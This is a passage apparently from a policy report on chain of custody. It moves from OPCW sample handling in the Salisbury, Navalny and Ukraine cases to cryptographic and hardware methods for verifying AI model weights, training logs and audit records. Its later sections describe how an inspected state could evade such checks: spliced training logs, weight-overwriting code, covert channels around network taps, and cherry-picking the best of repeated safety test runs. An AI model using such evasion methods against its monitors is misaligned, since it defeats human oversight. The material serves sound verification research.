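| B | 3Q | Positive control |
| C | Nothing | Blank |

Without the last column, the report seems to describe two toxic chemicals from Salisbury. The laboratory has made no mistake, and finding 3Q is evidence that its method works. Anyone who obtained the report without the key could misread it, or could mislead others by not mentioning that a sample might be a control.

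Governments could not check the OPCW's answer against the laboratories' original reports, which the OPCW withholds from member states to protect the laboratories' identities. But each laboratory that reported 3Q knew which coded item had contained it, and would have had reason to doubt the OPCW's explanation if that item had also contained the nerve agent.

Spiez could not say publicly whether Lavrov was right, or even whether it had taken part. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* explained that Spiez's contract with the OPCW required confidentiality. The Swiss delegation told the Executive Council that a Spiez report would not have contained the kind of language Lavrov had quoted. This is evidence against his quotation, but it does not directly address the chemistry.

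The BZ claim had other problems. The Soviet Union had its own variant of BZ, known as Substance 78, according to The Trench. Lavrov also acknowledged that the laboratory had identified A-234, a Novichok agent, and the presence of BZ would not have changed that finding. The patients' symptoms are poor evidence of BZ because atropine, a standard treatment for nerve agent poisoning, blocks the same receptors and can cause similar confusion. The enzyme results are more useful because BZ does not block acetylcholinesterase.

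Wilson said it was alarming that Lavrov had named the laboratory, because the OPCW works hard to keep the laboratories' identities secret, according to CTV News' *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent*. But the Swiss foreign ministry had all but revealed Spiez's role on 27 March, when it told journalists it was waiting for the results of the investigation.

To make this kind of accusation harder, the OPCW could give the chair of the Executive Council a sealed note, before sending out the samples, that lists the chemical in each control and its code. If someone leaked a laboratory report, the chair could open the note in front of the accused state. A control chemical with no military history would also help, but it might not test how well the laboratories detect chemical weapons.

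### Identifying a chemical and identifying its user

Üzümcü's explanation addressed the BZ claim but could not show who had poisoned the Skripals. Wilson acknowledged that neither Dstl's analysis nor the OPCW's identified the country or laboratory that had made the agent.

The OPCW found that the agent was very pure. Wilson took this to mean that a highly sophisticated laboratory had made it. That inference is reasonable but doesn't single out Russia. Purity also makes it harder to match a sample to a stock. Impurities helped investigators link the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun to Syria's stock, but the Salisbury samples contained almost none. Investigators also had no declared Russian stock of Novichok to compare them with.

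Britain based its accusation on Russia's technical means, record of assassinations and motive, and much of the support came from intelligence. Nebenzia answered that any properly equipped laboratory could make the agent. He pointed out that a US database had included the agent's mass spectrum, supplied by the Army's laboratory at Edgewood, since 1998. This is a fair reply to the argument that only Russia had the means, since a laboratory outside Russia evidently had enough of the agent to measure it.

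The police evidence does not depend on that argument. According to McLeish, about 250 detectives reviewed thousands of hours of security camera footage and took more than 1,400 statements. In September prosecutors charged two Russian men, whom May identified as military intelligence officers.

On 30 June 2018 the nerve agent used in Salisbury poisoned Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess died on 8 July. The OPCW team took blood from Rowley and tissue at Sturgess's autopsy. On 13 August it sampled a small bottle that police had seized from Rowley's house. The contents were 97 to 98% nerve agent, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) for Amesbury.

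The laboratories could identify impurities in the other 2 to 3%, but the OPCW could not say whether the two attacks had involved the same batch, because nobody knew how the bottle had been stored and because moisture and weather had affected the Salisbury samples. OPCW custody began only when the team sampled the bottle's contents, so the evidence for the bottle's earlier history came from the police record and witnesses.

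### Russia's demand to take part

Russia's ambassador to the OPCW argued in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2018) that the Convention contains no procedure for independently verifying one state's findings. The wording of paragraph 38(e) counts against this argument, because it covers technical evaluation of chemicals and does not exclude those a member has already analysed. But he was right that Article IX also provides a procedure for states to question one another. Russia sent Britain a list of questions under that article on 13 April.

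Russia had also proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but the Executive Council rejected the proposal on 4 April, with only six votes in favour. Shulgin said two weeks later that Russia would not accept any conclusions unless its experts saw the victims, the OPCW's analytical material and all of Britain's information.

Meeting Russia's demand for access to the victims and Britain's whole file would have given a suspect access to a criminal investigation. The request for the spectra was more reasonable, since chemists outside the laboratories cannot check an identification without them. Shulgin said the Secretariat had given this material only to London, whereas Üzümcü said it did not share the full laboratory reports with any member state. At Britain's request, the OPCW did send every member its full, unredacted report, so Russia had much more than the public summary, which did not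 name the chemical.

### Navalny in 2020

Alexei Navalny, Russia's leading opposition politician, fell ill on a domestic flight on 20 August 2020. Doctors in Omsk treated him until an air ambulance took him to the Charité hospital in Berlin on 22 August. He had therefore spent two days in a Russian hospital before Germany, the accusing government, had any access to him. On 2 September the German government announced that a military laboratory had found a Novichok agent in his samples. Laboratories in France and Sweden then confirmed the finding.

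Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance, and an OPCW team collected its own blood and urine samples from Navalny in early September. Designated laboratories analysed them for the OPCW, which published a summary on 6 October. The samples contained traces of a nerve agent similar in structure to the Novichok chemicals that members had added to the control lists in 2019. This agent was not on the lists, but its use was still illegal because the Convention prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon.

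Russia replied that doctors in Omsk had found no poison and complained that Germany would not share its results. In November Lavrov suggested that the agent might have entered Navalny's body in Germany or on the flight there. Russia also asked the OPCW to send experts to work with its own, but the visit never took place.

The OPCW's custody record can be used to rebut a claim that Germany swapped the samples, but not Lavrov's suggestion that Navalny may have been poisoned in Germany, because the record doesn't cover the two weeks before the team arrived. Navalny's collapse on a Russian aircraft is strong evidence against that suggestion, because a poisoning in Berlin would not explain it. The best physical test would have used blood that the hospital in Omsk took before he left Russia. If any survived, the OPCW could have checked its DNA against the Berlin samples and looked for the same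 agent.

A positive result would have disproved the German explanation, but a negative one would have been weak evidence. A clean result from the portion of a sample that an inspected state keeps is also weak evidence, and in this case no inspector had even sealed the blood.

### Navalny and epibatidine

Navalny died in an Arctic prison colony on 16 February 2024. His widow, Yulia Navalnaya, said in September 2025 that his associates had taken biological samples out of Russia and that laboratories in two countries had concluded that he was poisoned. In February 2026 the British, French, German, Dutch and Swedish governments announced that analyses of samples from Navalny had confirmed the presence of epibatidine, a poison first found in South American frogs. Russia rejected the accusation.

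Navalny's supporters obtained the samples, and the governments' laboratories received them later. The public account does not establish who took them from the body, when, or how they travelled. No OPCW team collected samples, unlike in 2020.

Britain was more cautious about this case when it addressed the OPCW. In the October 2026 statement published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, it stated as fact that Novichok was used against Navalny in 2020, but said that Russia had "highly likely" used epibatidine in 2024. It made the same distinction in the November statement published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. It did not mention an OPCW analysis of the 2024 samples in either statement.

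If the governments handed over some of the material, the OPCW could do more than repeat their analysis:

| Question | Possible test | What would remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is epibatidine present? | Two designated laboratories analyse coded portions with controls | Whether someone added it later |
| Is the material from Navalny? | Compare its DNA with his 2020 samples or with relatives | When and where someone collected it |
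| Did it enter a living body? | Look for products that the body makes from epibatidine | Who gave it to him |

The last test would be the most useful against an allegation of tampering, because someone who added pure poison to a sample tube would not reproduce the mixture left by a living person's metabolism unless they knew what else to add. But the test would need more research than a routine nerve agent test, and the traces might be too faint after death.

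Although Britain calls epibatidine a toxin, it is a small molecule of about 209 atomic mass units. Chemists can therefore identify it with the mass spectrometry they use for nerve agents, and don't need the special methods and planned laboratory network for large biological toxins such as ricin. The missing custody record is a greater difficulty than the chemical analysis.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

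Ukraine's samples also came from people on one side of the dispute, but the OPCW could examine how those people had collected them. Ukraine said that on 20 September 2024 a Russian drone dropped a grenade into a trench occupied by its soldiers. Ukrainian personnel collected the grenade's shell and some soil from the trench. An OPCW team later received the samples on a technical assistance visit.

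The team had not seen the samples being collected, so it examined the documents, digital files and witness testimony. The OPCW reported in November 2024 that this evidence supported an unbroken chain of custody. Two designated laboratories, working separately, found CS, a type of tear gas, in the shell and in soil from the trench. The OPCW reported CS again in February 2025, in samples from three incidents in October 2024.

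In the Khan Shaykhun investigation, the OPCW treated samples collected by others as secondary evidence even when other evidence supported them. The same caution is sensible here. A complete Ukrainian record makes a mix-up unlikely, but it cannot rule out that the people who kept it staged the incident. The soil sample helps show that the grenade was used in the trench, since a used shell could easily have been brought from elsewhere. Soil from an unaffected part of the trench would also help by showing whether CS was already widespread there.

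Unlike sarin, CS is legal for police to use in riot control, but the Convention forbids its use as a method of warfare. A laboratory can identify CS in a soil sample but cannot tell whether it came from a police grenade or a military one, so inspectors also need to know where the munition landed and what was happening there.

CS is too common for its chemistry alone to show who used it. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Drone video, radio intercepts, the grenade's type and the position of the front line would be better evidence of who dropped a grenade.

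### Ukraine's national report

In a national report in November 2026, Ukraine said it had documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using munitions with riot control agents or other toxic chemicals since 2022, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot*. The report highlighted the September 2024 attack. The OPCW said designated laboratories had confirmed CS in samples collected at the site. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to halt the alleged use.

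Britain told the OPCW's annual conference that the Secretariat had confirmed that the report's methodology met the organisation's own high standards. Even if this account is accurate, it does not mean that inspectors checked every case. The confirmed samples come from a few incidents that Ukraine chose, and the laboratory result establishes the presence of CS, but not of the other toxic chemicals that Ukraine and Britain also allege.

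Inspectors could test the total by examining the evidence for randomly chosen cases. If they found no false reports among 60 cases, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 5%. Even at a 5% error rate, more than 13,000 of the 14,000 cases would be valid. But chemical samples probably survive from only a minority of cases, so inspectors would often have to rely on video, medical records and witnesses.

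The 34 countries and the EU called for the next steps to include identifying the perpetrators through the OPCW, as did Britain. In June 2018 the OPCW's members decided that its Secretariat could help a state investigating a chemical attack on its territory to identify those responsible, if the state asked. Such an investigation would need much more evidence than the samples in which CS has already been confirmed.

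### What Russia challenged

Russia's objections concerned different stages, and only some of them had an answer in the custody record:

| Case | Russia's position | Evidence that answers it | What the evidence cannot settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salisbury | Britain controlled the investigation | OPCW sampling with its own equipment, followed by sealing | Events at the sites before the team arrived |
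| Salisbury | Someone injected a patient | Exposure of Bailey, who was conscious | Who used the agent |
| Salisbury | A laboratory found BZ | The OPCW's record of which item was the control | Outsiders could not check the record themselves |
| Navalny, 2020 | The poisoning may have happened in Germany | Illness on a Russian flight, with OPCW samples confirming the agent | Exactly when and how he absorbed it |
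| Navalny, 2024 | Denies poisoning him | The governments' analyses | Custody from the body to their laboratories |
| Ukraine | Denies using illegal munitions | Documents and testimony about collection, with CS in the samples | Who dropped the grenade |

Russia asked for analytical data in both the Salisbury case and the 2020 Navalny case, and the OPCW could meet more of that request without revealing which designated laboratories analysed the samples. After those laboratories had reported, the OPCW's own laboratory, whose identity is already public, could analyse a reserve portion and release the spectra to all member states with the results from the blank and the control. Russia could still say that the host state had contaminated the site or the patient, but its chemists could check the identification themselves.

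## Carrying custody rules over to digital evidence

Several of the disputes over samples also involved files, such as the videos from Douma and the camera footage from Parchin. A government can challenge a file much as it challenges a soil sample, by claiming that someone swapped, altered or fabricated it. Inspectors can't put a physical seal on a file, but cryptographic tools can do some of what a seal does.

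### Hashes and hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words it reduces to a one-line hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

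Nobody can practically recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or find two files with the same hash. Finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten billion years for a machine making a billion trillion attempts a second. Mathematical shortcuts are a more realistic danger. In 2017 researchers used one to produce two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. The parties to a long-lasting treaty would therefore need to hash their files again with a newer function before anyone broke the old one.

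In a hash commitment, one party gives the other a file's hash but keeps the file. When the first party later shows the file, the other hashes it and compares the two hashes. A match proves that this is the file that was originally hashed, but not that its contents are true.

In the Salisbury case, a cryptographic commitment could have served the same purpose as a sealed note about the control sample. If the OPCW had given every member state a hash of its key to the samples beforehand, Russia's own experts could later have checked that nobody had rewritten the key.

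A short key is easy to guess, however. Three coded items have six possible orders, and if the control might contain any of 5,000 chemicals, there are only 30,000 possible keys. A laptop could hash them all in under a second and find the one that matches. The OPCW would have to add a long random number to the key before hashing it, and reveal the number along with the key.

### Merkle trees

A single hash is inconvenient for a large log, because checking any part of it requires the whole log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, covers many records with one hash and still lets the owner show them one at a time. With four records, A, B, C and D, it works as follows:

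1. The owner hashes each record.
2. The owner hashes the hashes of A and B together, and does the same for C and D.
3. The owner hashes those two results together. The final hash is the root, which the owner hands over.

To prove that C was in the set, the owner shows C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The checker repeats the calculation and should get the same root. The other three records stay secret if they contain random numbers to prevent guessing. For a set of 10,000 records, each proof needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

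A Merkle root can be used to prove that a record belonged to the committed set, but not that the set was complete, because the owner could have left a record out before building the tree.

### Signatures, timestamps and attestation

To sign a file digitally, the signer applies a private key to the file's hash, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures, so a state could later disown a signature by claiming that its key was stolen. The parties therefore need a custody record for the keys too.

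For a trusted timestamp, an outside authority receives a hash of the file, adds the time and signs both. This proves that the file existed by then, but it could be years old or forged a minute earlier. To set an earliest date as well, the checker can publish a new random number each morning and require it in that day's records. Nobody could have completed a record containing Tuesday's number before Tuesday. The parties can use several authorities in case one is willing to backdate a file.

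Hardware attestation is a signed report from a computer chip about the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the software loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the checker, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. A valid report proves that something holding the chip's key signed a statement that this software had loaded, but not that the software's input was true or that no other computer was running something else.

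The checker also has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes some such security features as already commonplace in AI chips. But it also lists unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust. A state that buys its chips from a rival would be in a similar position to Iran when a rival's weapons laboratory analyses Iran's swipes.

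### Physical practices and their digital counterparts

| Physical practice | Digital counterpart | Where the pairing holds | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seal | A hash that both sides sign | Any change to the file changes the hash | Someone can read or copy the file without changing it |
| Split sample | A copy for each party | All the copies are identical | Every copy gives away the file's secrets |
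| Retained portion | The state keeps the file and the inspectors keep its hash | The state cannot swap the file unnoticed | The state can delete the file or refuse to show it |
| Coded label | A random file name, with the owner's details removed | The label does not reveal the origin | The language, format or contents may reveal it |
| Blank | A log that the organisers know to be honest | It exposes a method that raises false alarms | It tests the analysis, but not how anyone collected the log |
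| Positive control | A log containing a known falsehood | It shows that the checker can find that kind of falsehood | It says little about other kinds |
| Second laboratory | A second team with its own software | Both teams start from identical data | Both will accept a good forgery made before the first hash |

Digital controls are much easier to make than physical ones. Making thousands of blank swipe cloths would be a burden for the IAEA, whereas a program could produce that many logs quickly. Each log would need different contents, because a laboratory could recognise a repeated file by its hash.

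A hash also protects only the file it was computed from. Mittelsteadt proposed fitting a system with a device that would occasionally hash its code and broadcast the result, which would help inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge between visits. But a cheating owner could try to feed the device a clean copy while the system ran something else.

He also proposed a sensor that would learn the pattern of electromagnetic radiation a computer emits and report any change. Research funded by DARPA, a US military research agency, had used a nearly identical method to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. Emissions also change as circuits age, so the sensor could raise false alarms, as the Puck seal did.

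### Exact copies and the secrets in them

Two copies of a file with the same hash contain exactly the same data, whereas two jars of soil can differ. If laboratories disagree about the file, the disagreement must therefore come from the analysis. Copying uses up none of the original, and a digital sample need not degrade as sarin does.

Investigators still want the original where they can get it. The OPCW's *Investigative Science and Technology* (2019), a report by a working group of the organisation's science advisers, describes the goal as preserving evidence in its most original form, "not a copy, no matter how exact". This is probably because a disk holds more than its visible files, including fragments of deleted ones. Investigators can lock the disk away and work on a complete copy, using hashes to show that the two match.

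A gram of soil from a factory reveals something about what the factory makes, but a copy of a company's program that is good enough to analyze is the product itself, and so is worth stealing. The OPCW's designated laboratories have to return unused samples, and the Secretariat can weigh what comes back, but nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. A state therefore has a stronger reason to keep its files at home than the United States has for keeping its chemical samples at home.

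Scrambling the file does not yet offer much protection. Mittelsteadt considered obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still runs but people can't understand it. He cited DARPA's estimate that the best techniques of the time took about a day to crack. A safer arrangement is to leave the file with the state, give the inspectors its hash, and analyse the file on a computer that both sides guard. Baker and colleagues listed building such "trusted clusters" among the tasks still to be done.

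Leaving the file with the state reverses the usual OPCW arrangement, in which the inspectors take most of the sample and the state keeps a portion. If the state destroys the file, the inspectors cannot rebuild it from its 64-character hash. An agreement would have to specify what happens when a state can't produce a file it has committed to. The IAEA's rules offer a model, since its Board can act without proof of a diversion.

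### Checking a random part of the log

With a Merkle tree, the state can show inspectors a small part of a log and keep the rest secret. Suppose that it has committed to 10,000 log segments, of which 100, or 1%, are false. If the inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that they miss every false one is

(9,900 / 10,000) × (9,899 / 9,999) × … × (9,601 / 9,701) ≈ 4.7%.

They therefore find at least one about 95% of the time. The result is much worse if the state needs to falsify only a few segments:

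| False segments among 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95% | About 294 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

The parties should therefore work out how much of the log a serious violation would have to falsify. If it would always be at least 1%, they can protect more of the state's secrets by cutting the log into smaller segments. With a million segments, 300 checks still catch a 1% falsification about 95% of the time, but they reveal only 0.03% of the log, compared with 3% if there were 10,000 segments. The segments must remain large enough for an inspector to recognise a false one. If inspectors recognised only half of the false segments they opened, the chance of catching a 1% falsification would fall from 95% to about 78%.

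The state must commit to the whole log before the inspectors choose which 300 of its 10,000 segments to check. If it knew their choice beforehand, it could make those segments accurate and falsify any of the others, and the inspectors would find nothing wrong however carefully they looked.

The state may also worry that inspectors will pick the segments with the most valuable secrets. The two sides can make the choice together:

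1. The state hands over the root of its Merkle tree.
2. The inspectors choose a long random number and hand over its hash.
3. The state announces a random number of its own.
4. The inspectors reveal their number, and the state checks it against the hash.
5. An agreed program combines the two numbers and uses the result to select 300 segments.

Neither side can steer the selection, because each has to fix its number before learning the other's. The rules must treat any selected segment that the state cannot produce as false, because otherwise the state could hide false segments by claiming to have lost them.

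### The first record

If an official writes a false log, then hashes it, signs it and obtains a timestamp, every later check will succeed because nobody has changed the log since it was hashed. This is the digital equivalent of planting physical evidence, which Iran alleged had happened with the uranium particles.

A forged file can be harder to expose than a planted substance. Uranium and sarin carry impurities and isotopes that reflect how they were made, whereas a forger can put any text in a file and give it any creation date. The disk may still contain traces of the forgery, but the state can replace the disk.

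Frequent commitments make forgery harder. If a state commits to a three-month log only at the end, a forger can write all of it knowing what happened and what the inspectors have asked. If the state commits every hour, the forger has to produce about 2,160 instalments, each before knowing what will happen in the next hour. Each instalment also has to match records that the forger does not control, such as readings from an electricity meter that the inspectors check.

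Inspectors can also supply the device that makes the first record. In Syria, the OPCW provided sealed video cameras with GPS, and government personnel used them to monitor destruction work in dangerous places. The seal made it harder to alter the recording before the OPCW received it, but it could not prevent someone from staging a scene.

Early commitments can also protect an innocent state. If an intruder plants an incriminating file on its computers, the state can show that the file was not in the set it committed to before the intrusion. This evidence is not conclusive, because a guilty state could have kept a second set of records that it never committed to.

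### What the OPCW's working group recommended for images

The problem of the first record is most familiar from photographs and videos. The OPCW's Director-General asked the working group which technologies could ensure chain of custody and verify authenticity, "especially in regard to digital images and video recordings". After five meetings and more than 100 briefings, the group made 36 recommendations in December 2019.

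Its direct answer, Recommendation 23, was to consider electronic tracking devices that travel with samples and record how people handle them. It also suggested considering blockchains. A blockchain is a shared list in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. This is useful when the parties do not trust any single authority to keep the list. But neither technology can distinguish a genuine image from one that was fabricated or altered before it was recorded.

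The group also advised the OPCW to work with specialists who assess whether open-source material is authentic, and noted that police experts already examine the data attached to videos. For sites that inspectors cannot reach, it wanted procedures for outsiders to collect evidence with time stamps and location data, and it mentioned eyeWitness to Atrocities, a phone application that helps the public document such evidence. For Douma, this would have meant having specialists examine the videos and comparing the videos with the buildings. That could show whether someone had edited a video, but it would be less useful for answering the charge that rebels had staged the scene.

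A later working group, on artificial intelligence, made 16 recommendations in March 2026, none of them about authenticating images. The closest recommendation, in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was for a system to help staff process member states' declarations. The system would have to preserve the original submissions and keep every transformation traceable. The OPCW would need the same kind of record for images, and a way to judge whether the first version is authentic.

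### International standards

ISO/IEC 27037, from 2012, is the main international standard for collecting digital evidence. It covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve evidence, and is aimed mainly at the first people on the scene. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27037* (2026), a guide by a private company, the standard does not cover analysis, admissibility in court or the weight evidence deserves. It also leaves out cloud computing, which is a serious gap for any agreement on large data centres.

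The ISO/IEC (2012) standard is still in use. According to its catalogue entry, the committee confirmed it unchanged in 2018, and another review closed in December 2023. A newer ISO draft on collecting and transporting forensic items refers readers to it for recovering data from digital storage.

The companion standard ISO/IEC 27042 (ISO/IEC, 2015) covers the later stage of analysis, including whether others can repeat and reproduce it. ISO/IEC 27043, adopted in Europe as *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2016), covers the whole investigation, starting with preparations before an incident.

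Newer work concerns the origin of media files. Content Credentials, a format from the industry coalition C2PA, attaches a signed history to a file. Version 2.3 extended it to live video. A draft international standard, ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, describes the format. A related standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), was marked for revision within months of publication.

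Inspectors could use such a history to check which device or program signed a picture and whether anyone had changed the file since. It would not show whether the picture was true, as AgentWiki, an unofficial online reference, points out. Someone could photograph a fake image on a screen, and the camera would still sign the photograph correctly.

The evidence-handling standards also assume that investigators can take a device away or copy its contents. A state under inspection is unlikely to allow either for its most secret files, so an agreement would need its own rules for examining a file that never leaves its owner.

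## A custody procedure for model weights, training logs and audit records

If a file may never leave its owner, inspectors need a record that begins while the computer is still working. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, gives the most detailed plan for making one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a similar plan but does the checking in a different place. Baker and colleagues compared six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail.

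Cankaya assumes that the inspected state and all its companies may be colluding to hide a violation, and that the inspectors' government may be trying to steal the state's model weights.

### Recording at the source

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Telephone companies and stock exchanges already use taps, and Deutsche Börse records its Frankfurt trading traffic with 60 devices. Cankaya would put taps on the cables that connect each group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips to everything else. These cables carry users' prompts in and the model's answers out.

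Each tap begins with a splitter, two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light passes from one into the other. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can check it under a microscope. The copied signal goes to a simple device with no software, which hashes the traffic in small groups of packets. The device cannot distinguish a prompt from a software update and sends out only hashes.

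The tap sends the hashes out on another split fibre, so the state and the inspectors receive the same ones. The state recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and would notice if the tap had hidden stolen data among them. Timestamps could also hide a few bits, so the tap doesn't send them, and each side records when each hash arrives.

The state keeps the traffic and writes a manifest listing what it claims the traffic was. For example, it might claim that a particular sequence of consecutive hashes covers the answer to a particular prompt. Inspectors can test any entry later, so they don't have to trust the manifest.

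Taps work less well for training, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. Inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster cables inside it, and engineers are still studying whether simple splitters work at those speeds. Until they know, custody of a training run will depend more on saved files.

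### Sealing, sampling and recomputing

Cankaya treats tamper-indicating seals as a useful extra, because nobody knows every way a rival state could defeat one. Cameras, sensors or guards of varied backgrounds would watch the equipment and record who enters and what they touch. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen parts, and could take a splitter to a laboratory and cut it open if a spare was ready.

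The guards also have to stop the state from sending data around the tap, for example by radio or along power lines. Cankaya considers it much more practical to keep such hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. A channel of one kilobit per second carries 10.8 megabytes a day, so copying out a model of 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take about 35 years. That limit would prevent someone from smuggling out a model, but 10.8 megabytes is also nearly two million words of text, enough for a small group to use a model secretly.

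Once the state has committed to every segment of the record, inspectors choose some at random and send their choice into the checking room over a one-way optical link. The state supplies the matching plaintext, and at least three small computer clusters check it independently. The state, the inspectors and a third party each trust a different cluster. The clusters have different suppliers, hardware and software, so one hidden weakness is unlikely to affect them all.

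Each cluster confirms that the plaintext matches the hashes and reruns the computation. The rerun requires fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. A simple trusted computer therefore controls each fast chip, passing on the inputs but withholding the result that the state claimed. A sabotaged chip then cannot copy that result, much as a designated laboratory does not know which coded vial is the control.

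A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and by default it consists of the hashes that the inspectors asked about. The check can also end early:

- If the state cannot produce plaintext that matches its hash, it has failed the check.
- If the rerun gives a different output, the state may have lied about the work or the settings, or something may have malfunctioned. The two sides investigate.
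- If the clusters disagree with one another, no result comes out and the disagreement itself starts an investigation.

A device could be rigged to leak one bit of secret information by failing, so the two sides would agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

Cankaya would put the checking room inside the state's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. Harack and colleagues would use a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, to which the state would send encrypted data. One shared site is easier to guard than a room in every data centre, and Cankaya concedes that each extra room is another place where secrets could leak. But the government hosting the neutral site could seize it if the agreement collapsed. For the most valuable weights, a state would probably insist on a checking room in its own data centre.

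### What the state has to keep

| Record | What to keep | How inspectors check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Every checkpoint (a copy saved during training) and the exact version in use | Compare hashes, then rerun some answers |
| Training logs | Code, data and their order, random seeds, software versions, chip types and settings | Repeat the training between two neighbouring checkpoints |
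| Audit records | Prompts, full outputs, replies from other programs, scoring code and a list of every test begun | Rerun the model's part and compare the rest with outside records |

Storing weights costs little. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so 500 checkpoints would fill 500 of the two-terabyte drives that Baker and colleagues priced at $90, for a total of $45,000. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the state of the training algorithm, which could multiply that total several times, but the cost would still be trivial for a project on this scale.

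A state could falsify training logs by joining pieces of different runs into one history. Only the segments at the joins would be false, and random sampling would rarely find one among thousands. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every segment with tests that take little compute. For example, the weights should not change abruptly between checkpoints, and the model should still show memorization of its most recent training data. If inspectors can also confirm that the starting weights and the order of the data were random, the state cannot prepare a convincing forgery in advance.

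The code could cheat too, by overwriting the weights with values hidden in the "data". Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors accept only code of the form

new weights = old weights + update(gradients),

where a gradient measures how changing each weight would change the model's error. A program that just loads prepared weights doesn't fit this form. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences. The check on data order also fails for reinforcement learning in which a model generates its own training data as it goes.

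Audit records are harder to recompute because inspectors can rerun the model's side of a test but cannot make a website or another program repeat its original reply. Those replies should be recorded separately, where the system under test cannot reach them. The records should also list every test begun, because otherwise a developer could run a safety test twenty times and hand over only the best result.

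Users' prompts may contain medical or military secrets, so keeping them is risky. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting them after perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong. Cankaya would rather keep the evidence, because a cheater would then have to evade future inspection software too. As a compromise, inspectors could pick a random sample of records by their hashes, without seeing the contents, and the state could keep those records for years and delete the rest.

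### What each design trusts

Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would enclose AI chips and a verification device in a tamper-resistant case that would not need guarding. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build a case that can withstand tampering by a powerful state.

| Design | What it trusts | Existing chips? | How far it has got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chip, with a neutral data centre (Harack and colleagues) | The chip's maker and its secret keys | Recent ones, such as NVIDIA's H100 | The features are on sale; the data centre needs a roadmap |
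| Network devices, with a neutral data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Hardware that both sides have inspected | Yes | Familiar components, but unknown cost and difficulty at scale |
| MIRI's low-trust system (Cankaya) | Each side's own computers, simple optics and guards | Yes | Prototypes of some parts |
| FlexHEGs | The case and the device inside it | Some versions; the strongest need redesigned hardware beside the chip | A proposal |
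| Power meters and other sensors (Baker and colleagues) | The meters, and estimates of how efficiently chips work | Yes | Unsolved problems in the analysis |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence (Baker and colleagues) | People | Yes | In use in other fields |

The disagreement over chips matters most for timing. Harack and colleagues think that security features already in chips could allow a quick start, and that devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of concentrated work. New on-chip features would take years to spread. Cankaya answers that a rival government would not trust a chip vendor to resist its own authorities, and that researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip without adding any components. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with the simplest. Given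 that record, the low-trust design is the safer choice between rivals, though the chip features might be enough among allies.

Only some parts of the MIRI system exist. University researchers have built a switch that strips hidden signals from network traffic, and the engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments on verifiably wiping a computer's memory. Cankaya knew of no commercial tap that hashes traffic in the required way, and nobody had built the signal-stripping switch as fixed hardware that software attacks could not alter.

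### When recomputation does not match

Two computers can get different answers to the same sum even if neither has been tampered with. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 at each step and ends at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. AI chips add many numbers at once in an order that can change from run to run, and the resulting tiny differences can occasionally change a word in a model's answer.

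Cankaya proposes recording what determines the order of the arithmetic operations: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests, a single whole number, changes constantly. Cankaya's emulator used such information to reproduce the rounding of a small open model, Qwen3 4B, but it was not built for speed. Baker and colleagues' simplest solution is to use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order does not affect the result.

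Inspectors could also accept approximate matches, which is easier but gives a cheat room to hide data in the permitted differences.

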